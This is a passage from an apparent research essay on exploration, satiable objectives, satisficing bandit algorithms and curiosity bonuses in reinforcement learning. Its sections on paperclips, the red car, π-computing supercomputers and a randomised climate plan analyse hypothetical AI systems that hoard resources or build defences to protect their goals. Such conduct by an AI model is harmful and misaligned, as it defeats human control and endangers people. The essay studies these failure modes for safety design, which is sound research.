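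Rentschler and Roberts's results don't contradict these. None of their three arms was a safe favourite from the start, and their random training data included every arm. Exploring can be the best policy for an ordinary objective even when training on that objective fails to find it. Metoyer's agents similarly got stuck when they had an action that reset their needs.

A satiable agent should be especially prone to this trap if it has an option that almost meets its need. If the agent in the patch example needs 7 units a day, it has to make good use of its discovery for nine days to come out ahead, compared with two days if it needs 10 or more. Early in training, it is unlikely to be that consistent. But it also loses less if it never finds the better patch.

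First-Explore avoids the trap, but it ignores losses during exploration. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trying a new recipe this way might endanger people or damage the kitchen, even if its reward penalised both. The explore policy also looks only one episode ahead, so it can miss discoveries that take two steps to become useful.

Later work has tried similar changes to what counts as success. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setting in which the agent gets several free episodes before the only one that counts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), which trains search agents, has an option to ignore the reward from chosen episodes so that the agent can explore in them.

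Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, instead score an agent by the best of several tries. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and it is the left one with probability 0.75. With a single try, the agent should always press left. If it gets two tries and only the better one counts, it does best to press left with probability 0.75 on each try, which raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.81. Once it knows which button gives the reward, it should press only that one, so the incentive to explore disappears on its own.

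In Craftax, a large survival game, this method earned 11.9% of the maximum reward. A standard algorithm earned 9.3% alone and about 11.9% with a bonus for varied actions. Nishimori and colleagues say their agents' behaviour looked more like random variation than a planned search for information, which may not be enough when a discovery takes many deliberate steps.

### Whether only beginners need a curiosity drive

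Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, takes a position between these views in an argument revised in January 2026. Byrnes thinks a system that learns from scratch needs a curiosity drive early in training, because it knows nothing about the world or itself and can't tell what would be useful to find out, but that its designers can probably turn the drive off later. In Byrnes's example, a knowledgeable AI trying to invent a better solar cell looks for new information, and even for surprises, because it has learned from experience that this is a good way to invent things. Byrnes also doubts that curiosity is enough at the start, since a system might study patterns in clouds forever and ignore people. It may need a separate drive to pay attention to things such as human language.

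The patch example supports the main argument. Once the agent has a reasonable estimate that the far patch is good with probability 0.4, it can decide whether to look without valuing novelty for its own sake. A beginner has no basis for that estimate, but a curiosity drive leads it to explore anyway.

HyperX shows that turning the drive off can go wrong. Its novelty bonus faded on a schedule, whether or not the agents had learned to use their discoveries, and their exploration faded with it. So designers can't rely on a fixed schedule, though this doesn't refute Byrnes, whose argument concerns an agent that is already capable. Designers could remove the bonus temporarily and check whether the agent still explores where exploring is useful. They would also have to check that it stops where exploring isn't useful, because removing a bonus from the reward doesn't necessarily remove a liking for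 novelty that training has already produced.

Byrnes's argument is about systems that start with no knowledge. A language model learns from text written by people who have already explored a great deal, so it has some idea of what kitchens contain and which experiments are worth running before it receives its first reward. That knowledge could replace much of the early exploration.

The evidence so far is encouraging but indirect. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small pretrained model on its reward across three attempts at the same task, with no curiosity bonus. At Minesweeper, it succeeded 44% of the time on the first attempt and 74% within three, while the best model with ordinary training went from 52% to 55%. Before this training, the model varied its attempts even more but rarely won. It seems to have gotten this variety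 from pretraining and learned to use it from the reward across attempts. But neither this study nor Rentschler and Roberts's trained the same network without pretraining, so neither shows how much pretraining contributed.

An agent also can't learn from text what is in its particular surroundings. A pretrained agent may know that larders usually contain food, but not that someone emptied this one last night.

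## When an agent with a good-enough target can stop exploring

If an agent's objective is satiable, the natural time to stop exploring is when it finds something good enough. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon combined "satisfy" and "suffice" into "satisficing", which means accepting any option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Researchers have since worked out how much exploration a satisficing agent needs, mostly in a very simple setting.

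### Why the search for the best option never ends

That setting is the bandit problem, whose options are called arms after the levers of slot machines. Here each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. Regret is the agent's total shortfall against a standard, in this case always pulling the best arm.

Suppose arms A, B and C give average rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and single rewards vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. An agent looking for the best arm soon favours C, but it can't yet rule out that A or B is better and has just had unlucky results. To check, it has to pull them again, and each pull earns less on average than pulling C would, by 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. The agent would lose more by overlooking a better arm when more steps remain, so it has to be surer that C is best before it stops checking.

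Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 how much checking this takes. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, give the version for rewards like these. Over a long run of $T$ steps, the agent must pull each inferior arm at least about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \ln T$$

times, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the arm's distance below the best one.

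| Steps | Pulls of A | Pulls of B | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 345 | 97 |
| 1 million | 111 | 691 | 193 |
| 1 billion | 166 | 1,036 | 290 |

The regret grows logarithmically with time, slowly but without bound. Bandits are also a mild case, because no arm can destroy the agent. An agent that must find the best behaviour in every possible world eventually has to try everything, including actions that might destroy it.

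### A threshold instead of a best arm

Now give the agent a threshold $S$ of 0.5, so that B and C pass and A falls short by 0.2. Its satisficing regret is the total amount by which the arms it pulls fall below the threshold:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(S - \mu_t,\, 0)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the true average of the arm the agent pulls at step $t$. The agent gets no credit for pulling C instead of B, and a surplus at one step doesn't cancel a shortfall at an earlier one.

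The agent looking for the best arm still does badly by this measure because it keeps going back to A. Its satisficing regret is at least about 11 after a thousand steps, 22 after a million and 33 after a billion.

*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) proves that a simple algorithm does better. It pulls each arm once. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest observed average if that average is at or above the threshold, and otherwise picks an arm at random. In the example, its expected satisficing regret is at most 14.6, however long it runs.

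After the first try, the agent can pull A for only two reasons. The first is that lucky results make A appear to pass. The chance that A's observed average is still at or above 0.5 after $n$ pulls is at most $e^{-0.02n}$, and these chances add up to less than 50 over all $n$. The agent therefore pulls A for this reason fewer than 50 times on average, and at 0.2 each, these pulls add at most 10. The second reason is that no arm appears to pass, not even C, so the agent picks at random. C's true average is well above the threshold, so by the same reasoning C appears to fail on at most about 22 of its own pulls. Random picks choose A as often as C, so they add at most another 22 pulls of A, or 4.4. The first try adds 0.2.

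An agent that wants the best arm has to learn about the arms it isn't using, which means giving up pulls of the arm it currently prefers. A satisficing agent only has to check whether its current arm is good enough, and each pull of that arm provides more evidence, so it stops exploring other arms even though it never becomes certain about the one it uses.

In Michel and colleagues' simulations with 20 arms, four of which passed, a more elaborate version called Sat-UCB soon settled on a passing arm. The satisficing regret of UCB1, a standard algorithm that looks for the best arm, kept growing.

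### Whether the agent has to be certain

Reverdy and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. They described a satisficing agent by two numbers, the threshold and a tolerated chance of error, $\delta$. An agent with $\delta = 0.05$ accepts an arm once it is more than 95% sure that the arm meets the threshold. An agent with $\delta = 0$ requires certainty, which no finite number of pulls can give. They claimed that the second agent never stops exploring and that its regret grows logarithmically with time, even though it has a threshold. They found that regret can stay finite if the agent tolerates some error.

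The claim about $\delta = 0$ is wrong. For the three arms above, it implies that any agent must pull A at least about 307 times in a million steps, but Michel and colleagues' simple algorithm pulls it at most 73 times on average. They traced the mistake to a theorem about agents that pull several arms at once and so have to identify all the best ones, whereas a satisficing agent needs only one arm that passes. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard's *Correction to “Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems”* (2021) repairs the proof of a different theorem, about how well their threshold algorithm performs.

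The result with a tolerated error still holds, but regret stays finite partly because of how it is defined. Once the agent is confident enough in an arm, further pulls of that arm add no regret, even if the arm falls short of the target. With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent pulls A at most about 450 times while it is not yet confident enough. After that, it has up to a 5% chance of settling on A, which would lose it 0.2 at every step. Averaged over all cases, this loss could reach 10,000 over a million steps, and none of it counts as regret under this definition.

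An agent that explores for a while and then commits permanently has the same problem, because any fixed chance of having chosen wrongly makes its expected loss grow without limit. The simple algorithm avoids this by continuing to track the average reward of its current choice and exploring again if that average falls below the threshold.

### Too many arms to test

Testing arms one at a time works with three arms or twenty, but not when the agent is choosing a price or a dose from a continuous range. Some choices will then fall just below the threshold, and telling them from choices that pass takes an enormous number of pulls.

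Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, designed an algorithm called SELECT for such problems. It works in rounds:

1. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm, one that looks for the best arm, for a limited time, and picks at random one of the arms that algorithm pulled.
2. It pulls the chosen arm a set number of times to collect data.
3. It keeps pulling the arm for as long as a cautious estimate of its average stays at or above the threshold. If the estimate falls below, a new and longer round begins.

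The cautious estimate is the observed average minus $\sqrt{4 \ln n / n}$, where $n$ is the number of pulls in the last two steps. With a typical learning algorithm, the searches and tests quadruple in length each round. If the observed averages match the true ones, arm C can first pass in the fourth round, after 256 pulls, when its estimate is 0.8 − 0.29 = 0.51. Arm B, which is closer to the threshold, first passes in the sixth round, after 4,096 pulls.

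SELECT's expected satisficing regret is also constant if some arm beats the threshold. Each extra round roughly doubles the possible regret, but once the rounds are long enough, the chance of needing another one is at most a quarter. The expected regret from each later round therefore shrinks by about half or more, so the total is finite. The constant depends on how far the best arm exceeds the threshold, so a target just under the best achievable result still takes a lot of exploration.

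A few runs can go very badly even when the average is constant. Feng and colleagues also give a version that makes large losses much rarer. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) applies a similar scheme to agents with limited resources.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) instead sets the target relative to the best arm, as the first arm within some distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The difficulty of the search then depends on how common such arms are, not on the total number of arms. Settling for an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best could lose 100,000 in total reward over a million steps, but that loss doesn't matter to an agent whose needs are already met.

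In most real tasks, actions also change the agent's situation. Treating each complete policy as an arm would be impractical, since even 20 states with two actions each give over a million policies. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner show in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* that constant satisficing regret is possible in this harder setting too, if some policy beats the threshold.

### Targets out of reach

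All these guarantees hold only if some arm meets the target. If none does, satisficing regret grows in proportion to time whatever the agent does. Sat-UCB and SELECT then look for the best arm. This is sensible if the designer wants good results, but a target set too high turns a satisficing agent into a maximising one.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a rule that has no such fallback. Each arm's value is its share of all pulls so far, $\rho$, multiplied by how far its observed average is above the threshold:

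$$I = \rho\,(\bar r - S)$$

The agent pulls the arm with the highest value. If an arm is above the threshold, pulling it raises its share of pulls and so its value, and the agent keeps pulling it. If every arm is below the threshold, all the values are negative, and the agent turns to arms it has rarely tried because their values are close to zero. Similarly, foraging animals tend to prefer unreliable food sources when they expect to fall short of what they need, and reliable ones otherwise.

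Suppose two arms average 0.8 and 0.5 and the threshold is 1. The agent can tell which arm is better, but it keeps pulling both because neither reaches the threshold. It ends up dividing its pulls so that the two values are equal, which gives the worse arm 2/7 of them. It loses an average of 0.3 on each of those pulls, or about 86 per thousand steps, for as long as it runs.

Shinriki and colleagues found the same thing in 1,000 simulations with eight arms that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. When the threshold was halfway between the average rewards of the two best arms, regret stayed low, as an earlier theorem by Tamatsukuri and Takahashi predicts. When the threshold was 1.0, exploration didn't settle and regret against the best arm grew linearly.

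In an adjusted version, the agent lowers its threshold as evidence builds up. The threshold stays a little above the best observed average, and the gap shrinks as the agent becomes surer that the other arms are worse. With observed averages of 0.8 and 0.5, a threshold of 1 drops to about 0.95 after five pulls of the worse arm, 0.84 after ten and 0.80 after twenty. At 0.84 the rule would give the worse arm only about a tenth of the pulls. In the simulations, the adjusted threshold led to much less regret than the fixed one. But the proof of finite regret assumes a fixed threshold, so nobody has shown that the adjusted version always works.

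| Algorithm | Some arm meets the target | No arm meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm of Michel and colleagues | constant satisficing regret | eventually picks arms at random |
| Sat-UCB | constant satisficing regret | looks for the best arm |
| SELECT | constant satisficing regret | looks for the best arm |
| Shinriki and colleagues, fixed threshold | finite regret if only the best arm passes | never settles |
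| Shinriki and colleagues, adjusted threshold | low regret in simulations | lower regret than with a fixed threshold, in simulations |

The agent learns to accept less, but its threshold never rises above the one its designers set. Raising the threshold after every success would be riskier, because the agent would then be searching for the best arm in small steps.

### Paperclips and the red car

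The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an AI with a limited goal might use unlimited resources. An AI that wants a million paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, because it might have miscounted. It therefore keeps making or counting paperclips to reduce the remaining doubt. The AI with the red car in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* has the same problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to build defences as well, so that nobody could paint the car blue. Something it wanted to protect until the end of time would give it a reason to prepare for aliens who might arrive in millions of years. (Their argument from a single insatiable preference is a separate one.)

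Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a car is red, and each inspection halves its remaining doubt. The first inspection adds 0.5 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. After any inspection, all later ones combined can't add more than that one did, but each still adds something. An AI that values every increase in confidence and has no other use for its resources will therefore never stop inspecting the car.

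The finite-regret theorems of Reverdy and colleagues assume a tolerated error above zero, whereas the argument assumes the AI tolerates no error. If the AI is content with 99.5% confidence, one inspection is enough and the others gain it nothing. The argument also holds only if the AI sees no downside to inspecting. If an inspection is as bad for it as losing 0.1 percentage points of confidence, it stops after three, even though it would still like to be certain.

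Michel and colleagues' theorem has no tolerated error, but its threshold can include one. Suppose the reward is 1 if the car is red and 0 if it isn't. Any painting method that works at least 99 times in 100 then meets a threshold of 0.99. An AI that insists on success every time has a threshold of 1, which no method reaches in a world with accidents, so the theorem doesn't show that such an AI would stop exploring. The AI in the argument is therefore in the same position as Shinriki and colleagues' agents with a threshold of 1.0, which never settled. It may do more damage, because a bandit agent can only pull arms, while a capable AI can use whatever it controls to raise its chances.

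The theorems so far also assume that the world stays the same, so an arm that passes today passes forever. Guarding drops that assumption. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that a single change at an unknown time is enough to bring back regret that grows like the logarithm of time. Because the agent doesn't know when the change will come, it can't just start afresh at that moment and has to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck. Over a longer period there are more chances of a false alarm, so it needs more evidence before it gives up an arm, and it loses reward while it collects that evidence. The agent can still achieve constant regret if one arm always passes and no passing arm ever falls below the threshold.

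Their algorithm responds to a change by finding another arm, so it guards nothing. The AI with the car has no substitute, and whether it needs guards depends on how long the car has to stay red. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody repaints an unguarded car. After ten days, the chance that it is still red is just over 99%, so an AI that needs 99% can leave it unguarded. After a year the chance is 69%, and after a century it is practically zero. Tolerating a 1% chance of failure therefore removes the reason to build defences only if the goal also has a deadline, because an AI whose goal covers all future time would miss even the 99% target without them.

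A target with a tolerance and a deadline can still be large. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could be fully satisfied with one solar system and still ruin the Earth in getting it.

### Indifference, and aiming at a value

A threshold rules out options that are too poor but treats all the others alike. If an agent must store at least thirty meals, buying thirty meals meets the threshold, and so does seizing every farm in the country. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximise, criticises satisficing because an agent that aims for at least a certain total could still maximise it.

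The bandit algorithms tend to favour the best of the good-enough arms rather than treating them all alike. Michel and colleagues' simple algorithm pulls the arm with the highest average among those that meet the target, and SELECT finds its candidates by running an algorithm that looks for the best arm. This does no harm when the arms are prices or slot machines. It could matter a great deal if the options with the highest payoffs were also the most extreme plans, and the regret bounds would not reflect the difference.

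SatisfIA's alternative is an aspiration, a target that the expected total should equal. As with a set point, overshooting is as much a miss as undershooting. The researchers showed that an agent with a correct model of its world can hit any target between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. The proof is easy, since the agent can choose at random between the plan with the lowest expected total and the plan with the highest, using probabilities that make the average equal the target.

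That method would be disastrous in practice. An AI asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature exactly matched the target.

The project's actual algorithm avoids this by choosing moderate actions at each step and passing an updated target to the next. In one of its examples, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there two times in three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Walking therefore gives an average of between 3 and 6 apples, and public transport between 2 and 4. If the target is 5, the agent has to walk, then buy two packs with a probability of two thirds and one pack otherwise. It comes home with either 3 or 6 apples, for an average of 5.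 With a target of 2, it can take public transport and buy one pack if it arrives.

Usually only one or a few plans give the highest possible total, while many give a middling one. A designer can choose among the many by other criteria, such as how little they change the world or how predictable their results are. Much of the safety then has to come from those criteria, as the climate example shows. The designer can also replace the exact target with a range, which leaves more plans to choose from.

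An aspiration can also apply to the probability of success. An AI that aims for exactly a 99% chance of a red car would miss its target if it raised the chance to 99.9%, so it has a reason to stop at 99%. A satisficing AI that needs at least a 99% chance has no such reason and might keep raising it.

These guarantees assume that the agent already has an accurate model of its world, which a bandit agent lacks. If the agent wrongly believes that the bus always reaches the market, it will take the bus, buy one pack and expect 3 apples, but get 2 on average. The basic algorithm gives it no reason to find out how often the bus gets there. SatisfIA's researchers deliberately left learning for later. Their design shows how an agent can aim at a moderate result once it knows enough, but not how much it should explore first.

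## Which curiosity bonuses run out

Designers often add a curiosity bonus to make an agent such as SatisfIA's explore. Whether the agent can ever get enough of the bonus depends on the formula. Amin and colleagues distinguish methods that add a bonus to the task reward from methods that ignore the task reward while the agent explores. Designers can use most of the formulas below in both kinds of methods.

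The bonus for each additional step can shrink towards zero while the total over all steps grows without limit. Totals in this section are undiscounted.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on $n(s)$, the number of times the agent has been in state $s$:

$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The designers choose $\beta$, which sets the size of the bonus. The formula pays the agent for going where it has rarely been. With $\beta = 1$, a single state pays as follows:

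| Visits so far | Bonus for the latest visit | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1,998.5 |

When the bonus for the $n$th visit to a state is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total has no limit. The last of the first $N$ bonuses is the smallest, at $1/\sqrt{N}$, so they add up to at least $N/\sqrt{N} = \sqrt{N}$, which grows without limit as $N$ increases. If the bonus were $1/n^2$, the total for a state would never exceed about 1.64.

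An agent earns a larger total bonus if it can spread its visits over many states. If it divides a million steps evenly among 100 states, it earns about 19,850. If every step leads somewhere new, as in the endless corridor of doors, the bonus never fades and the agent earns a million in a million steps.

Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an agent that counted identical images would find everything new. Designers often compare compressed descriptions of the images instead. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda (Belikov, September 2026), warns against rescaling each batch of the resulting novelty scores by its own average and spread. Suppose three episodes score 10, 20 and 30, and three later ones, when the agent hardly goes anywhere new, score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Rescaling turns both batches into the same three numbers, so the most novel episode in each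 batch keeps earning the same reward while the agent covers less and less ground.

### Novelty that returns every episode

With lifetime counts, an agent that has to cross twenty familiar rooms to reach a new one earns almost nothing on the way. Some designers therefore reset the counts at the start of each episode:

$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_{\text{episode}}(s)}}$$

Every room now gives its full bonus again on the first visit of each episode. In a building with 100 rooms and $\beta = 1$, one tour earns 100, so a thousand episodes with one tour each earn 100,000, even if the agent knew the whole floor plan after the first. The bonus is rather like hunger in that it falls during an episode and is back at full strength when the next one begins.

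### Prediction error

An agent can also earn a bonus for being surprised. It has a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the bonus is the size of the error:

$$r = \lVert s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \rVert$$

In a predictable world, the prediction error shrinks as the model improves. If it starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the bonuses add up to at most 2. If it falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total grows without limit, as it does for bonuses based on visit counts. A model that is too simple for its world also leaves a permanent error, so the bonus does not approach zero.

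Randomness has the same effect even when the agent's model is perfect. Suppose the agent watches a fair coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so it earns a total bonus of 500 over the first thousand tosses and another 500 over the next thousand.

### The noisy television

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* treats bits of information as a means to reward. For knowledge-seeking agents, by contrast, learning is the only goal. Orseau (2011) introduced these mathematical idealisations in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. They are related to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

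One early version, the entropy-seeking agent, earns $-\log_2 p$ for each observation, where $p$ is the probability it had assigned to that observation. An observation it gave a one in eight chance earns 3 bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is equivalent to seeking information if the world is deterministic. In such a world, an observation can surprise the agent only because the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that these agents learn to act optimally in the long run in any deterministic computable world.

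In a random world, an agent can keep being surprised without learning anything. Orseau described this flaw in the 2011 agent in an interview with MIRI, an AI safety institute (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013). The agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television screen forever.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, reproduced the failure in a grid world. A tile next to the agent's starting square produced random symbols from a large alphabet. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and kept watching the tile. With 1,000 equally likely symbols, for example, each symbol would earn them about 10 bits, while finding out whether the next square is open or blocked would earn 1 bit at even odds. A third agent, which sought information gain, ignored the tile. The environment was built as a trap, so the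 experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

The third agent was the design of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. They showed that it doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps that it could never leave. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. The reason noise earns it nothing is that expected surprise has two parts:

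$$H(O) = H(O \mid \Theta) + I(O; \Theta)$$

$H(O)$ is the agent's uncertainty about its next observation. $H(O \mid \Theta)$ is the noise, the part of that uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis $\Theta$. The mutual information $I(O; \Theta)$ is the rest, which is how much the agent can expect to learn about $\Theta$ from the observation.

| What the agent looks at | Expected surprise | Noise | Expected information gain |
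|---|---|---|---|
| A coin it knows is fair | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A room with an even chance of food | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| A coin of unknown bias, first toss | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

An agent that seeks surprise is indifferent among the three, while one that seeks information opens the door. (For the third row, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely.)

Agents built from large neural networks usually can't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, so designers may filter what the agents observe instead. Belikov suggests training a network to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took between them. The network's inner layers keep mostly the information that helps with this task. Static doesn't help, so an agent that predicts the output of these layers instead of the raw picture has little reason to watch static.

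Belikov calls this filter an easy workaround, but it can fail. If the agent can press a remote control that brings up a random picture, the change of picture reveals the action, so the filter may let it through. The filter may also remove things that matter but that the agent can't influence, such as the weather.

### Random network distillation

Another remedy is to stop predicting the future. In random network distillation, the designers take a neural network $g$ with random weights that never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers. They train a second network, $\hat g$, to produce the same numbers, using only observations the agent has already met. The bonus is the remaining mismatch:

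$$r = \lVert \hat g(s) - g(s) \rVert^2$$

The second network matches the first network's output closely on familiar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones. The bonus therefore works like a visit count that also treats observations similar to past ones as partly familiar.

A coin doesn't trap this agent, because there are only two pictures to learn, heads and tails, and their unpredictable order doesn't matter. Static is harder to learn because every frame is new, so the bonus fades only if $\hat g$ learns to copy $g$ on static in general.

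If each visit to a picture halves its mismatch, the total bonus from that picture is at most twice the first bonus, so a finite set of pictures gives a finite total bonus. But if $\hat g$ forgets old pictures while training on new ones, the bonuses for the old pictures come back, much as an animal becomes curious about an object again after forgetting it.

### Three bits from eight hypotheses

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent should explore if it wants as much information as possible. They measured the gain from an observation $o$ by how far it moves the agent's beliefs about the hypotheses $\theta$:

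$$g = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid o) \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid o)}{p(\theta)}$$

Suppose there is food in exactly one of eight rooms, and the agent thinks each room is equally likely. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a clue rules out four rooms, the agent gains 1 bit. It gains 1 bit from each of two more clues that halve the remaining rooms, and then it has located the food. After that, nothing it sees can earn it more, because it already knows where the food is.

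The agent can't get more by searching slowly. If it opens the first room and finds it empty, it gains $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. If it then finds the food in the second room, it gains $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits, which again brings the total to 3.

The general proof uses two results from Sun and colleagues. The expected gain from an action equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the observation, and expected gains from successive observations add up. The expected total over $T$ observations is therefore

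$$I(\Theta; O_1, \dots, O_T) = H(\Theta) - H(\Theta \mid O_1, \dots, O_T) \le H(\Theta)$$

$H(\Theta)$ is the uncertainty the agent began with, and the term after the minus sign is the uncertainty it ends with. Uncertainty can't be negative, so the agent's expected total can't exceed $H(\Theta)$. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the limit is three bits, however long the agent runs.

The agent's starting uncertainty can be finite even if it has infinitely many hypotheses. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the starting uncertainty is only two bits, because the agent considers nearly all of them very unlikely.

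### How an open-ended world breaks the limit

The limit holds if the hypotheses stay fixed, their total uncertainty is finite and one of them is true. A real agent may not meet any of these conditions.

Even a coin of unknown bias has infinitely many possible biases, and no small set of them holds most of the probability. Sun and colleagues note that the total expected information from tossing it grows like the logarithm of the number of tosses, reaching about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. The agent learns less from each toss than from the one before, but it can always learn the bias more precisely.

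Discounting gives the coin a finite total, but Sun and colleagues constructed an environment where the discounted total can still be infinite. It has an endless row of slot machines, and machine number $n$ has $n$ possible outcomes, so there is more to learn from later machines. If new machines become available fast enough, the information from them grows faster than any discount factor can shrink it. Sun and colleagues concluded that the environment's information content, or at least its growth, has to be bounded. The definitions in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* count only information received up to a set time, but that time may move as the agent ages, in which case it doesn't limit the lifetime total.

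An agent whose hypotheses are all false can earn information gain forever without learning anything. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. A head raises its confidence in the first hypothesis to 90% and earns 0.53 bits. A tail then returns it to even odds and earns another 0.74 bits, because this also changes its beliefs. Over 10,000 tosses, it returns to even odds about 80 times on average. Moving away from even odds and back earns it about 100 bits in total, although its starting uncertainty was only 1 bit.

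Part of this problem remains even when the agent's hypotheses include the truth. Sun and colleagues simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum of the gains from each draw rose steadily, while the net change in the agent's beliefs since the start went up and down. The three-bit limit applies to the total the agent expects under its own probabilities, and a lucky or misleading run can exceed it.

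Facts can also change after the agent has learned them. In Belikov's example, an agent watching a fair die is rewarded with $\ln 6$ nats, or about 2.6 bits, for every throw. This is consistent with the finding that information gain ignores noise, because Belikov's agent and the agent of Orseau and colleagues have hypotheses about different things. The agent of Orseau and colleagues is rewarded for learning the laws of its world, and soon has little left to learn about how the die behaves. Belikov's agent is rewarded for learning the present state of its world, including which face is up, so each throw gives it something new to learn. An agent rewarded for information about the present state could therefore watch dice, or the news, indefinitely.

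### Learning progress and the cellular automaton

Learning progress pays for improvement. Belikov defines it as the change in the agent's beliefs about the parameters of its model, which is information gain under another name. A cheaper version compares the prediction error before and after the model updates:

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

If the agent always measures its error on the same fixed test, these rewards telescope like reward for the fall in drive. An agent that starts with an error of 8 can earn at most 8. If it forgets something, it loses reward, and relearning only restores what it lost.

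Most agents measure the error only on what they have just experienced, so they can keep earning reward by relearning what they have forgotten. Suppose an agent can remember only one of two songs. Learning the first song erases the second, but the agent loses no reward because it isn't listening to the second song at the time. It can then keep switching songs and earn the same reward for progress each time.

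Belikov says that learning progress, unlike novelty and prediction error, isn't prone to rewarding an agent for watching noise. That is true of the full definition, but a version that takes less compute can fail because it measures improvement on the observation the agent has just learned from. Suppose an agent watching a fair coin moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result. Its error on that toss falls by a tenth, so it receives an average reward of 0.05 per toss forever, although its predictions of future tosses don't improve. Measuring the improvement on separate tosses removes this reward.

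Even a learning-progress bonus that ignores noise might not run out. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes imagines one system that studies clouds forever and another that studies Rule 110, a cellular automaton made of a row of black and white cells that all update at once. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. The rule is completely predictable, but it produces very intricate patterns. Byrnes suggests that an agent with only a curiosity drive might spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head, finding deeper and deeper patterns and ignoring the physical universe.

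There are only 256 rules of this kind, so an agent that doesn't know which one it is watching can gain at most 8 bits by finding out. An ideal reasoner would then know everything that follows from the rule and lose interest. A real agent has too little computing power to work out all the consequences at once, so each pattern it discovers can still improve its predictions. The three-bit argument leaves this out because it assumes perfect reasoning.

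In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes imagines an AI so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits. A real agent might stop finding patterns it could learn. Its learning progress would then fall to zero and the bonus would stop, though more computing power could start the bonus again.

### Policy entropy

Some bonuses don't depend on what the agent knows. Policy entropy pays for unpredictable choices:

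$$r = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that chooses each of four moves with equal probability earns 2 bits per step. If it makes one of the moves 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it earns 0.24 bits.

An entropy bonus keeps an agent from settling too early on one action, but it doesn't direct the agent anywhere new. The bonus also doesn't change as the agent learns. An agent that has mapped its whole world still earns 2 bits for a random step, so it can earn 2,000 bits over a thousand steps and another 2,000 over the next thousand.

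### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Belikov uses the standard definition from 2005, which treats the agent's actions as signals sent through the world. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an action $A$ can carry to the next state $S'$:

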